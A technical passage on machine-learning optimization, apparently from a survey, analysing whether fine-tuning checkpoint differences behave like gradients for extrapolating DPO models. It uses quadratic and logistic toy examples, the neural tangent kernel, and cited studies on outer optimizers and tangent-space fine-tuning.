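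In one example, the loss is quadratic with curvatures 10 and 1, $L=\tfrac12(10w_1^2+w_2^2)$. Training starts at (1, 1), where the loss is 5.5, and takes 20 steps with a learning rate of 0.05. Each step halves $w_1$ and multiplies $w_2$ by 0.95. The run ends at about (0.000001, 0.358) with a loss of 0.064, and the final weights minus the starting weights are about (−1.00, −0.64).

The cosine between the difference and the descent direction is 0.89 at the start and 0.54 at the end. A cosine of 0.54 would be very high for a model with billions of weights, but here even the best extrapolation coefficient, $\alpha=0.022$, cuts the remaining loss by only 4%. At $\alpha=0.5$ the loss rises about nineteenfold, to 1.25, because $w_1$ was already at its minimum and extrapolation moves it to −0.5.

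Taken separately, the two weights need very different coefficients. The best value for one direction is $r_i/(1-r_i)$, which is 0.56 for the flat weight and about 0.000001 for the steep one. Extrapolation applies the same coefficient to both, and errors in the steep weight cost ten times as much. Stopping the same run earlier or later changes the result considerably:

| Steps | Cosine at start | Cosine at end | Best α | Cut in loss at best α | Loss at α = 0.5, as a multiple of the loss at the end checkpoint |
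|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 76% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.051 | 4% | 4.1 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.022 | 4% | 19 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.0005 | 9% | 78,000 |

The cosine at the end checkpoint is higher after 100 steps than after 5, even though extrapolating by 0.5 does far more relative damage after 100. The damage depends on how much of the steep directions' slope remains, which a cosine doesn't measure.

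Zheng and colleagues extrapolated DPO models and got 44 to 83% of the gain that a constant slope would predict. In the example, extrapolating by 0.5 after one step achieves 51% of the predicted gain, but after 20 steps even the best coefficient achieves only 2%. The DPO models therefore seem to have been nearer the top of the table, which suggests that they had not yet settled in the directions that matter for reward. The comparison is rough because the reward is not the loss that DPO minimises.

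Models trained for longer on narrower tasks do behave like the lower rows. Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight image-recognition tasks and then multiplied each difference by factors from 0 to 3. Over a broad range, shrinking the difference left accuracy about the same or raised it. Enlarging it lowered accuracy, and at a factor of 3 every model did worse than CLIP had before fine-tuning. They also found that raising the learning rate tenfold, with the same number of steps, made the differences only five to seven times as long, whereas they would have grown tenfold if the gradients had stayed the same throughout.

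### A few steep directions and many flat ones

Curvatures in a neural network span a much wider range than 1 to 10. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, 2018) reports that after brief training, the gradient lies mostly in the few directions of highest curvature. A natural conclusion was that learning itself happens in those directions, and that a difference with a low cosine to the gradient must have missed what was learned.

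Later experiments contradict that conclusion. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports on small image classifiers that were trained normally for a while, then updated only along the steep directions or only along the remaining ones. The loss stopped falling when updates used only the steep directions, but it fell just as in ordinary training when updates excluded them, even though this removed most of the gradient. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) attributes the difference to stability, because a step size that is safe in the flat directions can be too large for the steep ones.

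The quadratic example can reproduce this with a learning rate of 0.2. The steep weight then flips between 1 and −1 forever, while the flat one shrinks by a fifth at each step. After 20 steps, the flips have cancelled and the difference is (0, −0.99). Its cosine with the starting descent direction is only 0.10, but it contains all of training's progress. So a low cosine with the gradient isn't always a bad sign, because the gradient can lie mostly along a direction where the weights oscillate without making progress. The slope and curvature along the difference are more useful than the cosine for extrapolation.

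### Minibatches, Adam and weight decay

Minibatch noise is one reason to prefer a difference to a fresh gradient. A gradient from one minibatch is the full gradient plus a random error. If the error is ten times as long as the full gradient, the cosine between the minibatch gradient and the full one is 0.10. If the full gradient then stays constant for 400 steps, its contribution to the sum grows 400-fold while the total of the independent errors grows only 20-fold, so the cosine rises to 0.89. A longer run averages out more noise but gives the gradient more time to change direction, and a difference from a moderately long run can be a better estimate of the current gradient than one minibatch gradient.

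The optimizer changes the direction too. Kallusky, Nandavanam and colleagues (2025), in *SNOO*, write the common optimizers in one form, as a matrix $P_t$ times an estimate $m_t$ of the gradient, so that

$$\Delta\theta=-\sum_t \eta_t\,P_t\,m_t.$$

For plain gradient descent, $P_t$ is the identity matrix. Adam scales each weight's update separately, dividing a running average of that weight's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. At the first step, both averages contain a single gradient, so the division leaves only the gradient's sign, and practically every weight moves by the same amount, $\eta$.

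That first step still has a positive inner product with the descent direction, since each weight moves downhill. Its cosine with that direction depends on how evenly the gradient is spread across the weights. If the entries follow a bell curve, the cosine is about 0.80. If 1% of the weights share almost all of the gradient equally, it is about 0.10, because the other 99% move just as far but barely reduce the loss.

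Per-weight scaling can also make extrapolation work better. If $P$ stays constant, the quadratic formula becomes

$$\Delta\theta=-\big(I-(I-\eta PH)^k\big)H^{-1}g.$$

The difference begins as a multiple of $-Pg$ and ends at the same Newton step as before. In the example with curvatures 10 and 1, the starting gradient is (10, 1), so Adam's initial scaling is 1/10 for the steep weight and 1 for the flat one. If the optimizer kept that scaling for all 20 steps, both weights would shrink by 5% per step and the difference would point straight at the minimum. Extrapolating by 0.5 would then remove 99% of the remaining loss instead of raising it nineteenfold. The difference's cosine with the raw descent direction at the end would be only 0.77, because that direction doesn't point at the minimum.

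Gradient size matches curvature only because of where training starts, and Adam's scales change as training proceeds. In a real network, noise also affects the scales, and scaling each weight separately can't fully correct for a steep direction that involves many weights. It is therefore hard to tell from the optimizer alone whether a given Adam difference will extrapolate better than one from plain gradient descent.

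Momentum, the running average in the numerator, matters less over a whole run. At a typical setting of 0.9, each gradient has a tenth of its effect immediately and the rest over later steps. Training ends before the last gradients have had their full effect, and the missing part adds up to about nine gradients, or 2% of a 500-step run. Momentum also means that a step isn't guaranteed to go downhill, because the average may point against the current gradient.

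A declining learning rate affects the weighting more. If the rate falls linearly to zero, the first half of the steps supplies 75% of the total weight in the sum. The difference then depends most on the early gradients, which are least like the gradient at $\theta_1$.

Weight decay adds a component that has nothing to do with the data. AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\rho$ at each step, where $\rho$ is the decay coefficient. With $\eta=0.0000005$, 500 steps and $\rho=0.1$, this shrinks the weights by about 0.0025%. For DPO differences of the lengths that Shiromani measured, the shrinkage would be between 2.5 and 25% as long as the difference. Extrapolation multiplies this component along with the rest of the difference. The effect is negligible when $\rho$ is 0.01 or zero. Rounding to a 16-bit format also removes the shrinkage from any weight that training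 did not otherwise change.

### Using differences in place of gradients

Several training methods already treat a checkpoint difference as a gradient. The difference is called a pseudo-gradient, and its sign is reversed so that subtracting it moves the weights towards the later checkpoint. Reptile (2018) is used to find starting weights that adapt quickly to new tasks. It trains briefly on one task, moves the starting weights part of the way towards the result, and repeats with another task. *Task Vector Descent* (Baumann, Hübotter et al., 2026) explains that Reptile's expected checkpoint difference approximates the gradient of the total loss along the short training path. The approximation ignores how changing the starting weights would alter the later steps.

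In distributed training, sending gradients between data centres after every step is slow, so each centre trains its own copy of the model for many steps and sends only the total change in its weights. DiLoCo averages these changes and passes the result to a second, outer optimizer. Kallusky and colleagues found that the method worked best with a single copy of the model, when there was nothing to average. The benefit came mainly from applying Nesterov momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into the next one, to successive changes from the same run.

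Their simplified version, SNOO, takes $K$ ordinary steps and computes the pseudo-gradient $s$, the weights before those steps minus the weights after. It then updates a running total $b\leftarrow\mu b+s$ and moves the earlier weights by $-\eta_{\text{out}}(\mu b+s)$. In one pretraining run of a 300-million-weight model, Kallusky and colleagues used $K=100$, $\eta_{\text{out}}=0.8$ and $\mu=0.75$, and reached AdamW's final validation loss in 78% as many steps. In larger runs, AdamW alone would have needed roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times the computation to reach the same performance.

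With those settings, the first outer update is 1.4 times the difference, the same as extrapolating with $\alpha=0.4$. If successive differences stay the same, the updates grow to 3.2 times the difference. This is good evidence that extrapolating beyond a short stretch of training can help, at least for pretraining loss.

Khaled, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD*, analyse when it should help. Multiplying the difference by more than 1 can make up for an inner learning rate that was too small, but no multiplier can make up for one that was too large. They prove convergence for convex losses under a condition which, for multipliers above 1, amounts to

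$$\alpha\;\le\;\frac{1}{k}\left(\frac{1}{4\eta h_{\max}}-1\right),$$

where $h_{\max}$ is the largest curvature and $k$ the number of inner steps. If $\eta h_{\max}$ is 0.01, the condition allows $\alpha$ up to 1.2 after 20 steps but only 0.048 after 500. Larger values may still work, since the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but the safe range shrinks as the stretch of training gets longer.

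Outer optimizers also have an advantage over a single extrapolation because training continues afterwards. In the example with curvatures 10 and 1, extrapolating by 0.5 after 20 steps raises the loss from 0.064 to 1.25. Five more training steps reduce it to 0.0016, compared with 0.038 after the same five steps without extrapolation. The overshoot in the steep weight disappears quickly, while the progress in the flat weight remains. ExPO extrapolates once, with no further training to correct the overshoot. The success of pseudo-gradients therefore only partly supports extrapolating a finished model.

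### When part of the difference is better

Baumann and colleagues studied the opposite of extrapolation, in which a model keeps only a fraction $\lambda$ of each difference. Their work concerns models that learn from one data source after another and forget earlier ones. Their method, Task Vector Descent, trains on $k$ minibatches from one source, moves the model to $\theta_0+\lambda\Delta\theta$, scales the optimizer's running averages to match, and continues with the next source.

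It might seem simpler to multiply the learning rate by $\lambda$. To first order the two do the same thing, but they treat curvature differently. Let $G$ be the sum of the minibatch gradients evaluated at $\theta_0$, and $C$ the correction for how earlier steps change later gradients. With plain gradient descent on minibatches, the two updates are

$$\text{scaled difference:}\quad -\lambda\eta\,G+\lambda\eta^2\,C+O(\eta^3),$$

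$$\text{lower learning rate:}\quad -\lambda\eta\,G+\lambda^2\eta^2\,C+O(\eta^3).$$

Scaling the difference preserves its direction, including the effect of curvature over the full-length run. Lowering the learning rate shrinks that effect faster than it shrinks the gradient term, so the difference points closer to the starting gradient.

In the 20-step example, halving the learning rate raises the cosine with the starting descent direction from 0.89 to 0.96 and gives a final loss of 0.18. Keeping half of the original difference leaves the cosine at 0.89 and gives a loss of 1.48, because it moves the steep weight back to 0.5. Lowering the learning rate is clearly better in this example, where the training loss is also the loss that matters.

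When performance on other data also matters, scaling down the difference can work better than lowering the learning rate. Baumann and colleagues continued the pretraining of a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on text from ten domains. They measured the average improvement across all ten in bits per token. With 512 consecutive minibatches from each domain, the improvement was 0.386 when they kept the full difference, 0.463 when they kept 60% of it, and 0.412 when they instead lowered the learning rate to 60%. When the domain changed after every minibatch, scaling the difference and scaling the learning rate gave nearly identical results, and keeping the full difference was best.

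Their explanation uses the same quadratic approximation as before, but with the average loss over all the data, $F$, in place of the trained loss. If the curvature of $F$ along the difference is positive, the best fraction is

$$\lambda^\star=-\frac{\nabla F(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta\theta}{\Delta\theta^{\top}\nabla^2F(\theta_0)\,\Delta\theta}.$$

Baumann and colleagues limit $\lambda^\star$ to values between 0 and 1. Without the upper limit, it also covers extrapolation, where the best coefficient is $\lambda^\star-1$. In the 20-step example, $\lambda^\star$ is 1.022, which matches the best $\alpha$ of 0.022. If a longer run makes the difference longer without changing its direction or the surrounding curvature, $\lambda^\star$ falls in inverse proportion to the difference's length.

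For the same difference, $\lambda^\star$ can be above 1 for the trained objective and below 1 for the wanted one. Computing the best fraction for $\Omega$ requires $\Omega$'s slope and curvature, and we can't get either from the preference data alone.

Baumann and colleagues' closest experiment to preference training taught a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights the style preferences of six users, such as avoiding emojis, one user at a time. A larger model simulated the users and judged the answers. Keeping 20 to 40% of each difference gave the best average win rate across all six users. These low fractions may not carry over to training on a broad mixture of preferences, because the model adapted to each user separately and some users had opposite tastes.

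How far each run went also mattered. Another experiment trained a model with 360 million weights on 200 books, one after another. Keeping only part of each difference helped at the three higher learning rates but reduced the improvement at the lowest, where the full steps were already too short.

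## Linearized fine-tuning and the neural tangent kernel

Curvature in a fine-tuning loss has two sources. The model's outputs can bend as the weights move, and the loss can bend as the outputs move. If $f$ is the model's output on one training example and $\ell(f)$ is the loss on it, the Hessian has one term for each source:

$$H=\ell''(f)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^{\top}+\ell'(f)\,\nabla^2 f.$$

Linearizing the model removes the second term. The remaining loss is much easier to analyse, and for DPO we can make exact statements about the direction of the checkpoint difference. These statements apply to a real model only to the extent that its outputs change linearly during fine-tuning, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

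### The linearized model and its kernel

The linearized model is the first-order Taylor expansion of the network around the start checkpoint:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Here $f(x;\theta)$ is a single number, such as the log-probability of a particular answer to the prompt $x$. Its gradient with respect to the weights stays fixed at its starting value. The model is linear only in its weights. Its output can still depend on the prompt in complicated ways, because the full network determines the starting output and gradient for each prompt.

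For example, let $f=w_1w_2$ and start at (3, 1), where the output is 3 and the gradient is (1, 3). At (3.1, 1.1), the linearized output is 3.4 and the actual output is 3.41. At (4, 2), the linearized output is 7 and the actual output is 8.

A gradient step on one training example also changes the outputs on others. If the learning rate is $\eta$, a step on the example $x'$ moves the weights by $-\eta\,\ell'\,\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$. The linearized output on $x$ then changes by

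$$-\eta\,\ell'\,K(x,x'),\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0).$$

$K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). If $K(x,x')$ is large and positive, a step that raises the output on $x'$ also raises it on $x$. If it is zero, the step does not change the output on $x$. For $n$ training examples, the kernel is an $n\times n$ matrix, so 200,000 preference pairs give 40 billion entries, far fewer than the Hessian has.

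The kernel comes from the theory of very wide networks. In 2018, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed that the kernel of a randomly initialised network stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. The linearized model then describes the whole training run. This is called lazy training. A pretrained language model has finite width and its weights are not random, so whether its fine-tuning is lazy has to be tested by experiment.

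If the output gradients stay fixed, plain gradient descent only adds multiples of them, so $\Delta\theta$ is a weighted sum of the training examples' initial output gradients. With a squared loss, the linearized loss is quadratic, so the earlier formula for $k$ steps holds exactly. The curvature still changes during training with a logistic loss such as DPO's, because $\ell''$ depends on the output.

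### When fine-tuning behaves like its linearization

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) defines kernel behaviour by two conditions. Each step must change the outputs by about as much as the first-order expansion predicts, and the output gradients must stay close to their values before training. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights that fills in missing words, on 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. They also solved each task by kernel regression, using only the gradients from before training.

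On 12 of the tasks, the kernel consistently reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Eight of those tasks also consistently met both conditions for kernel behaviour. With 16 examples per label, the kernel scored 88.3% on SST-2, a sentiment classification task, compared with 89.0% for fine-tuning. On TREC, a question classification task, the kernel scored 56.0%, compared with 80.3% for fine-tuning.

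Malladi and colleagues trace much of this variation to the prompt. Adding "It was ___" to the input, with "great" or "terrible" to fill the blank, turns sentiment classification into the kind of task the model was pretrained on. The TREC prompt added only a colon. On tasks where the kernel trailed fine-tuning by only 3 percentage points with prompts, it trailed by up to 16 points without them.

Their explanation is that a well-prompted model is already fairly good at the task and needs only a small change. They prove that wide networks show kernel behaviour if, before fine-tuning, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output approaches zero as width increases. DPO can't meet this condition, because its derivative with respect to the margin starts at −1/2 for every pair, however good the model is. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so DPO may still show kernel behaviour,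 but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

Malladi and colleagues also extend the kernel to Adam, whose early steps depend mostly on the sign of each gradient entry. The matching kernel is

$$K_{\text{sign}}(x,x')=\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla f(x';\theta_0)\big).$$

The kernel describes only early training, and the researchers cite concurrent work finding that no kernel describes later Adam training with large batches. The learning rate matters too. The kernel solved AG News, a task of sorting news by topic, but the best Adam runs on it didn't show kernel behaviour. The researchers suggest that the learning rate in those runs was too high for this.

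Their test of linearity is directly relevant to checkpoint differences because it multiplies the starting gradients by the actual weight change and checks how well the result predicts the fine-tuned model. A task passed if the linearized model recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. An approximation could therefore pass while missing up to half of the effect at $\theta_1$, which would make it a poor basis for predicting what happens beyond $\theta_1$.

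Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, prove how far fine-tuning can depart from its linearization. They add a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$, which pulls the weights back towards the start checkpoint. Let $a$ be the maximum rate at which the outputs change with the weights, $c$ the maximum rate at which the output gradients change, and $e_0$ the size of the initial error. For squared loss and training time $t$, they show that

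$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta_0\rVert\le 2ae_0\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda},$$

$$\lVert f-f_{\text{lin}}\rVert\le 2a^2e_0\left(\frac{4ce_0}{\lambda}+1\right)\left(t-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}\right).$$

With the penalty, the weights move at most $2ae_0/\lambda$, but the bound on the output gap keeps growing with time. As the penalty goes to zero, the bound becomes $4a^2ce_0^2t^2$, which grows with the square of training time, just as the second-order error in a sum of gradients grows with the square of the number of steps. The bound is also loose, since it isn't zero even for an exactly linear network ($c=0$). This is because the proof compares the penalised run with a linearized model trained without the penalty.

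Rahimi Afzal and colleagues measured the gap on RoBERTa-base using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small additions to the weight matrices instead of the matrices themselves. On SST-2, raising the penalty $\lambda$ from 0 to 50 reduced the distance moved from 2.52 to 0.29, but it reduced the output gap only from 2.79 to 1.71. A weak penalty of 0.1 gave a larger gap, 3.40, than no penalty. If the gap came only from second-order terms, reducing the distance almost ninefold should have reduced the gap about 75-fold. Part of the remaining gap may come from the penalty itself, as in the proof, but staying close to the start didn't make the two models agree closely.

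The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly for $\lambda$ up to 10. The researchers note that their theory covers only fine-tuning with this explicit penalty. DPO does not include this penalty.

For larger models the evidence is more favourable but less direct. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, tracked the kernels of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B during supervised LoRA training on financial text. The kernels changed in overall size, but their cosine similarity to the starting kernel, with each kernel matrix flattened into a vector, stayed above 0.99. They prove that a change in size alone affects the speed of training but not the path the outputs follow. At a cosine of 0.99, their bound still allows an error term about 14% as large as the upper limit on the main term.

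But a stable kernel doesn't guarantee stable gradients. The kernel contains only inner products between examples, and these don't change if all the gradients rotate together. Suppose two examples have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) at the start, and (0, 1) and (−1, 0) at the end. The kernel is the same both times, but each gradient has turned by 90 degrees, so the checkpoint difference could point well away from the final gradient. Malladi and colleagues also compared kernels to test whether gradients stayed fixed, and their test can't detect this kind of rotation either.

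Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, infer kernel behaviour in LLaMA-3-8B from the weights' mean drift, which stayed below 0.011. This is weak evidence, since weight changes from DPO can be tiny and still change the outputs a great deal. Kowsher and Chen treat the kernel as a model for predicting good designs, not an exact description of training. It worked well for this purpose. It implied that later token positions carry more of the training signal, and training through only the last 100 to 500 positions matched or beat full training in nearly all their tests.

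None of these four studies measured kernel behaviour during preference training. A lazy-training theorem exists for RLVR, but the linearized model remains an assumption for DPO. Sasaki and Sato base a theory on this assumption in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), and they acknowledge that it may not hold throughout the training of large models.

### DPO as logistic regression

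The DPO gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(-m_i)$, where $m_i$ is the pair's margin, so for $n$ pairs the descent direction is

$$-\nabla L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(-m_i)\,\Phi_i(\theta),$$

$$\Phi_i(\theta)=\beta\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)\big).$$

Statisticians call the gradient of a log-probability the score, so the feature vector $\Phi_i$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) treats the weight on each answer as an adaptive learning rate, which can be negative in DPO but not in SFT.

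At $\theta_0$ every pair has weight one half, so the first full-batch step follows the mean of the feature vectors, $-\nabla L(\theta_0)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i\Phi_i$. The weight is the same whether or not the SFT model already orders the pair correctly, and whether or not the pair is mislabelled. Pairs whose feature vectors have larger norms still contribute more.

The kernel also explains how DPO can make a preferred answer less likely. Suppose the preferred answer's score is (1, 0) and the rejected answer's is (2, 1). A small step on this pair moves the weights along the difference, (−1, −1). The preferred answer's log-probability changes in proportion to (1, 0) · (−1, −1) = −1, and the rejected answer's in proportion to (2, 1) · (−1, −1) = −3. Both fall, but the margin rises because the rejected answer falls further. In the linearized model, extrapolation multiplies both falls and the rise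 in the margin by the same factor.

Because the margins start at zero, their linearized form is just $m_i\approx\Phi_i\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$, with $\Phi_i$ fixed at its starting value. Since $-\log\sigma(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{lin}}(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i\log\big(1+e^{-\Phi_i\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)}\big),$$

which is an ordinary logistic regression on the feature vectors. Its second derivative along any direction $u$ is the average of $\sigma(m_i)\,\sigma(-m_i)\,(\Phi_i\cdot u)^2$. This is never negative, so the loss is convex.

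A convex function lies on or above each of its tangents. Taking the tangent at $\theta_0$ and evaluating it at $\theta_1$ gives

$$-\nabla L_{\text{lin}}(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta\theta\;\ge\;L_{\text{lin}}(\theta_0)-L_{\text{lin}}(\theta_1).$$

If training lowered the linearized loss at all, the right-hand side is positive and the checkpoint difference is a descent direction at $\theta_0$. This holds for any optimizer, batch size or learning rate, because the result depends only on the two endpoints. Version (a) of the claim, that the difference is an improving direction at the start checkpoint, therefore holds for the trained objective.

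It doesn't settle version (b), which concerns the end checkpoint. Suppose we train a one-weight model on ten pairs, nine with feature 1 and one, perhaps mislabelled, with feature −1. The loss is lowest at a weight of 2.2. A run that starts at 0 and overshoots to 3 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.35, but at 3 the loss increases with the weight, so the difference between the start and end weights is not a descent direction there.

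With plain gradient descent, the kernel shows when this can happen. Let $A_i$ be the sum of pair $i$'s weights over the run, so that $\Delta\theta$ is proportional to $\sum_iA_i\Phi_i$. The downhill slope along the difference at $\theta_1$ is then proportional to

$$\sum_{i,j}A_i\,\sigma(-m_j)\,K_{ij},\qquad K_{ij}=\Phi_i\cdot\Phi_j.$$

The $A_i$ and $\sigma(-m_j)$ are always positive, so if no two feature vectors have a negative inner product, the difference still points downhill at the end. The sign can reverse only if some pairs conflict, meaning that learning one reduces the margin of another. In the ten-pair example, the odd pair conflicts with the other nine.

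### A fixed kernel with a turning gradient

Even if every feature vector stays fixed, the gradient changes direction because the weights on the pairs change. Two pairs are enough to show this. Let $\beta=1$, and let the feature vectors be (4, 0) and (0, 1). They are at right angles, so neither pair affects the other's margin. With infinitely small steps, and leaving out the common factor of one half from averaging, the weights follow

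$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}=4\,\sigma(-4w_1),\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}=\sigma(-w_2).$$

Starting from zero, the first weight reaches 1 at $t=3.6$, when the second has reached 1.22, so the checkpoint difference is (1, 1.22). By then the first pair has a margin of 4 and a gradient weight of 0.018, while the second has a margin of 1.22 and a gradient weight of 0.23. The descent direction has changed from (2, 0.5) at the start to (0.07, 0.23).

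The first and last gradients have a cosine of 0.52, although the kernel never changed. The fine-tuning delta has a cosine of 0.80 with the first descent direction and 0.93 with the last. It estimates the last descent direction much better than the first descent direction does, because it includes the later steps, in which the second pair dominates. Extrapolating by $\alpha=0.5$ lowers the average loss from 0.139 to 0.076. A move of the same length along the last descent direction would lower it to 0.069.

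Sasaki and Sato measured how weight was distributed across pairs in real models by adding up each pair's weight over full DPO fine-tuning. They used 1,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4. If all pairs counted equally, the top tenth would have 10% of the total weight. After one epoch, the top tenth had about 12% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 11% in Mistral-7B-Instruct. After three epochs, it had 52% and 44%.

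For Llama, the share was 42% after the second epoch. Unless the total weight rose from the first epoch to the second, a tenth of the pairs must have received at least 70% of the weight during the second epoch. The difference after one epoch is therefore close to an equal-weight sum over the pairs, and in the linearized model it should resemble the starting gradient. In longer runs, the difference is increasingly weighted toward a minority of hard pairs, some of which may be mislabelled.

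Their theory also predicts that, if some direction raises the margin of every pair, the normalised difference converges over endless training to the direction that maximises the smallest margin. This direction depends only on some of the pairs, called the support pairs. In the two-pair example it is (1, 4), whose cosine with the first descent direction is 0.47. But convergence is slow. Training about 280,000 times as long would raise the ratio of the second weight to the first only from 1.22 to 3.3, so the limit poorly describes a run of a few hundred steps.

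Sasaki and Sato use the same theory to explain why DPO changes so few weights. The two answers in a pair often share tokens, which makes much of their scores cancel. In models with up to 9 billion weights, over 90% of the entries in a typical DPO feature vector were near zero, compared with 4 to 20% for SFT. This may be part of the explanation, but their proof assumes plain gradient flow, and Adam's per-weight scaling can turn even a tiny gradient into a full-sized step.

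### Why the DPO loss can keep falling

Pairs are separable if some direction $u$ gives $\Phi_i\cdot u>0$ for every pair $i$. Moving further along $u$ then raises every pair's margin and lowers its loss. The total loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so the linearized loss has no finite minimizer.

Separability is easy to achieve when there are many more weights than pairs. If the feature vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, some direction raises every margin by exactly 1. This is true even with randomly flipped labels, because flipping a label only reverses the sign of $\Phi_i$. The loss can therefore fall forever whether or not the preferences are correct.

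Extrapolation in the linearized model multiplies every margin by $1+\alpha$, the same operation as extrapolating the log-probabilities. The loss along the line is

$$L_{\text{lin}}(\theta_1+\alpha\Delta\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i\log\big(1+e^{-(1+\alpha)m_i}\big),$$

where $m_i$ is the margin at $\theta_1$. If the end checkpoint has a positive margin on every pair, this falls for every $\alpha$, however large. In the two-pair example, the steep first weight can't overshoot, because there is no minimum on the other side. That is the main contrast with the quadratic loss.

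If even one margin is negative, the loss eventually rises, because that pair's loss grows in proportion to $1+\alpha$. Suppose the ten-pair run stops at a weight of 1 instead of 3. The best coefficient is then 1.2, which lowers the loss from 0.41 to 0.33, and beyond about 2.9 the model is worse than at the end checkpoint. Preventing this requires the difference itself to separate the pairs, which separable data don't guarantee.

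The effect of extrapolation on the training loss also depends on the shape of the loss. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin, has a quadratic loss when the model is linearized. Once every pair has reached its target margin, any extrapolation moves them all past it and the loss rises. With DPO, the training loss can keep falling along the line even after the answers have begun to get worse.

### Training in the tangent space

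Instead of hoping that fine-tuning is linear, developers can train the linearized model itself. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard tried this in 2023 for task arithmetic, the practice of adding checkpoint differences to combine skills. In a linearized model the effects of two differences $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ on any output simply add up:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta_0+\tau_1+\tau_2)=f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\tau_1+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\tau_2.$$

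Two fine-tuning differences can still interfere even when their effects add. The second leaves the model's outputs on the first task nearly unchanged only if $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\tau_2$ is close to zero on that task's inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that differences from linearized training came closer to meeting this condition than those from ordinary fine-tuning, and combined better.

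If ordinary fine-tuning were already linear, the two kinds of training would give much the same differences, so the improvement is evidence against kernel behaviour in the image models studied. *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues, 2026) adds that linearized models tolerate a wider range of scaling coefficients, which also matters for extrapolation. But linearization roughly doubles the computation for training and use, and it can limit how well a model learns a single task.

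Sommariva and colleagues avoid the extra computation of running a linearized model by training an ordinary model to match its internal activations. The ordinary model kept the linearized model's useful properties and outperformed it at combining tasks. They conclude that task arithmetic needs approximately linear update directions, not strict linearization.

Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, applied the idea to preference training. Tangent-Space DPO keeps the original weights frozen and trains only a difference $\tau$. Each forward pass adds the first-order effect of $\tau$ to the frozen model's output. Erdogan trained one difference for helpfulness and one for verbosity on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using 6,000 preference pairs for each, from UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Each run lasted one epoch. The two differences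 were then combined as

$$\theta_0+\lambda_1\tau_{\text{help}}+\lambda_2\tau_{\text{verb}},$$

and compared with the same combination of differences from ordinary DPO. One measure was accuracy on held-out pairs, meaning how often the model gave the preferred answer a higher average log-probability per token:

| Coefficients (helpfulness, verbosity) | Ordinary DPO: helpfulness | Ordinary DPO: verbosity | Tangent-Space DPO: helpfulness | Tangent-Space DPO: verbosity |
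|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 79.9% | 27.9% | 78.6% | 30.5% |
| 0, 1 | 71.0% | 39.1% | 69.3% | 39.6% |
| 1, 1 | 42.3% | 46.1% | 79.2% | 36.5% |
| 1, 5 | 44.9% | 43.7% | 73.9% | 41.9% |

Either ordinary difference alone gave at least 71% accuracy on helpfulness, but the two together gave 42%. Together at half strength each, they gave 77%, so linearity seems to fail only once the combined step is long enough. The tangent-space differences kept most of their helpfulness even with five times the verbosity difference.

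The weight differences from ordinary fine-tuning may be an unusually hard case, though. Erdogan trained the helpfulness model at a learning rate of 0.00005, a hundred times the 0.0000005 that Zheng and colleagues give as an example for preference training. A more typical run would move the weights less and might stay closer to linear. The tangent-space runs also used lower learning rates (0.00001 and 0.000005) than the ordinary runs, so the two kinds of run differed in more than linearization.

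Both methods ranked fewer than half of the verbosity pairs correctly at every combination of the two differences. Erdogan also scored generated answers with a reward model, but these scores are hard to rely on because the helpfulness score for the ordinary helpfulness difference alone is 31.5 in one set of results and 50.5 in another, even though the accuracies in the two sets agree.

Erdogan reports that the helpfulness and verbosity differences were nearly at right angles in most layers, and takes this as a sign that the preferences are cleanly separated. But the ordinary differences were also nearly at right angles, as unrelated directions in such a large space are anyway. The combined accuracies are better evidence, since they measure whether one difference disturbs the other's effect.

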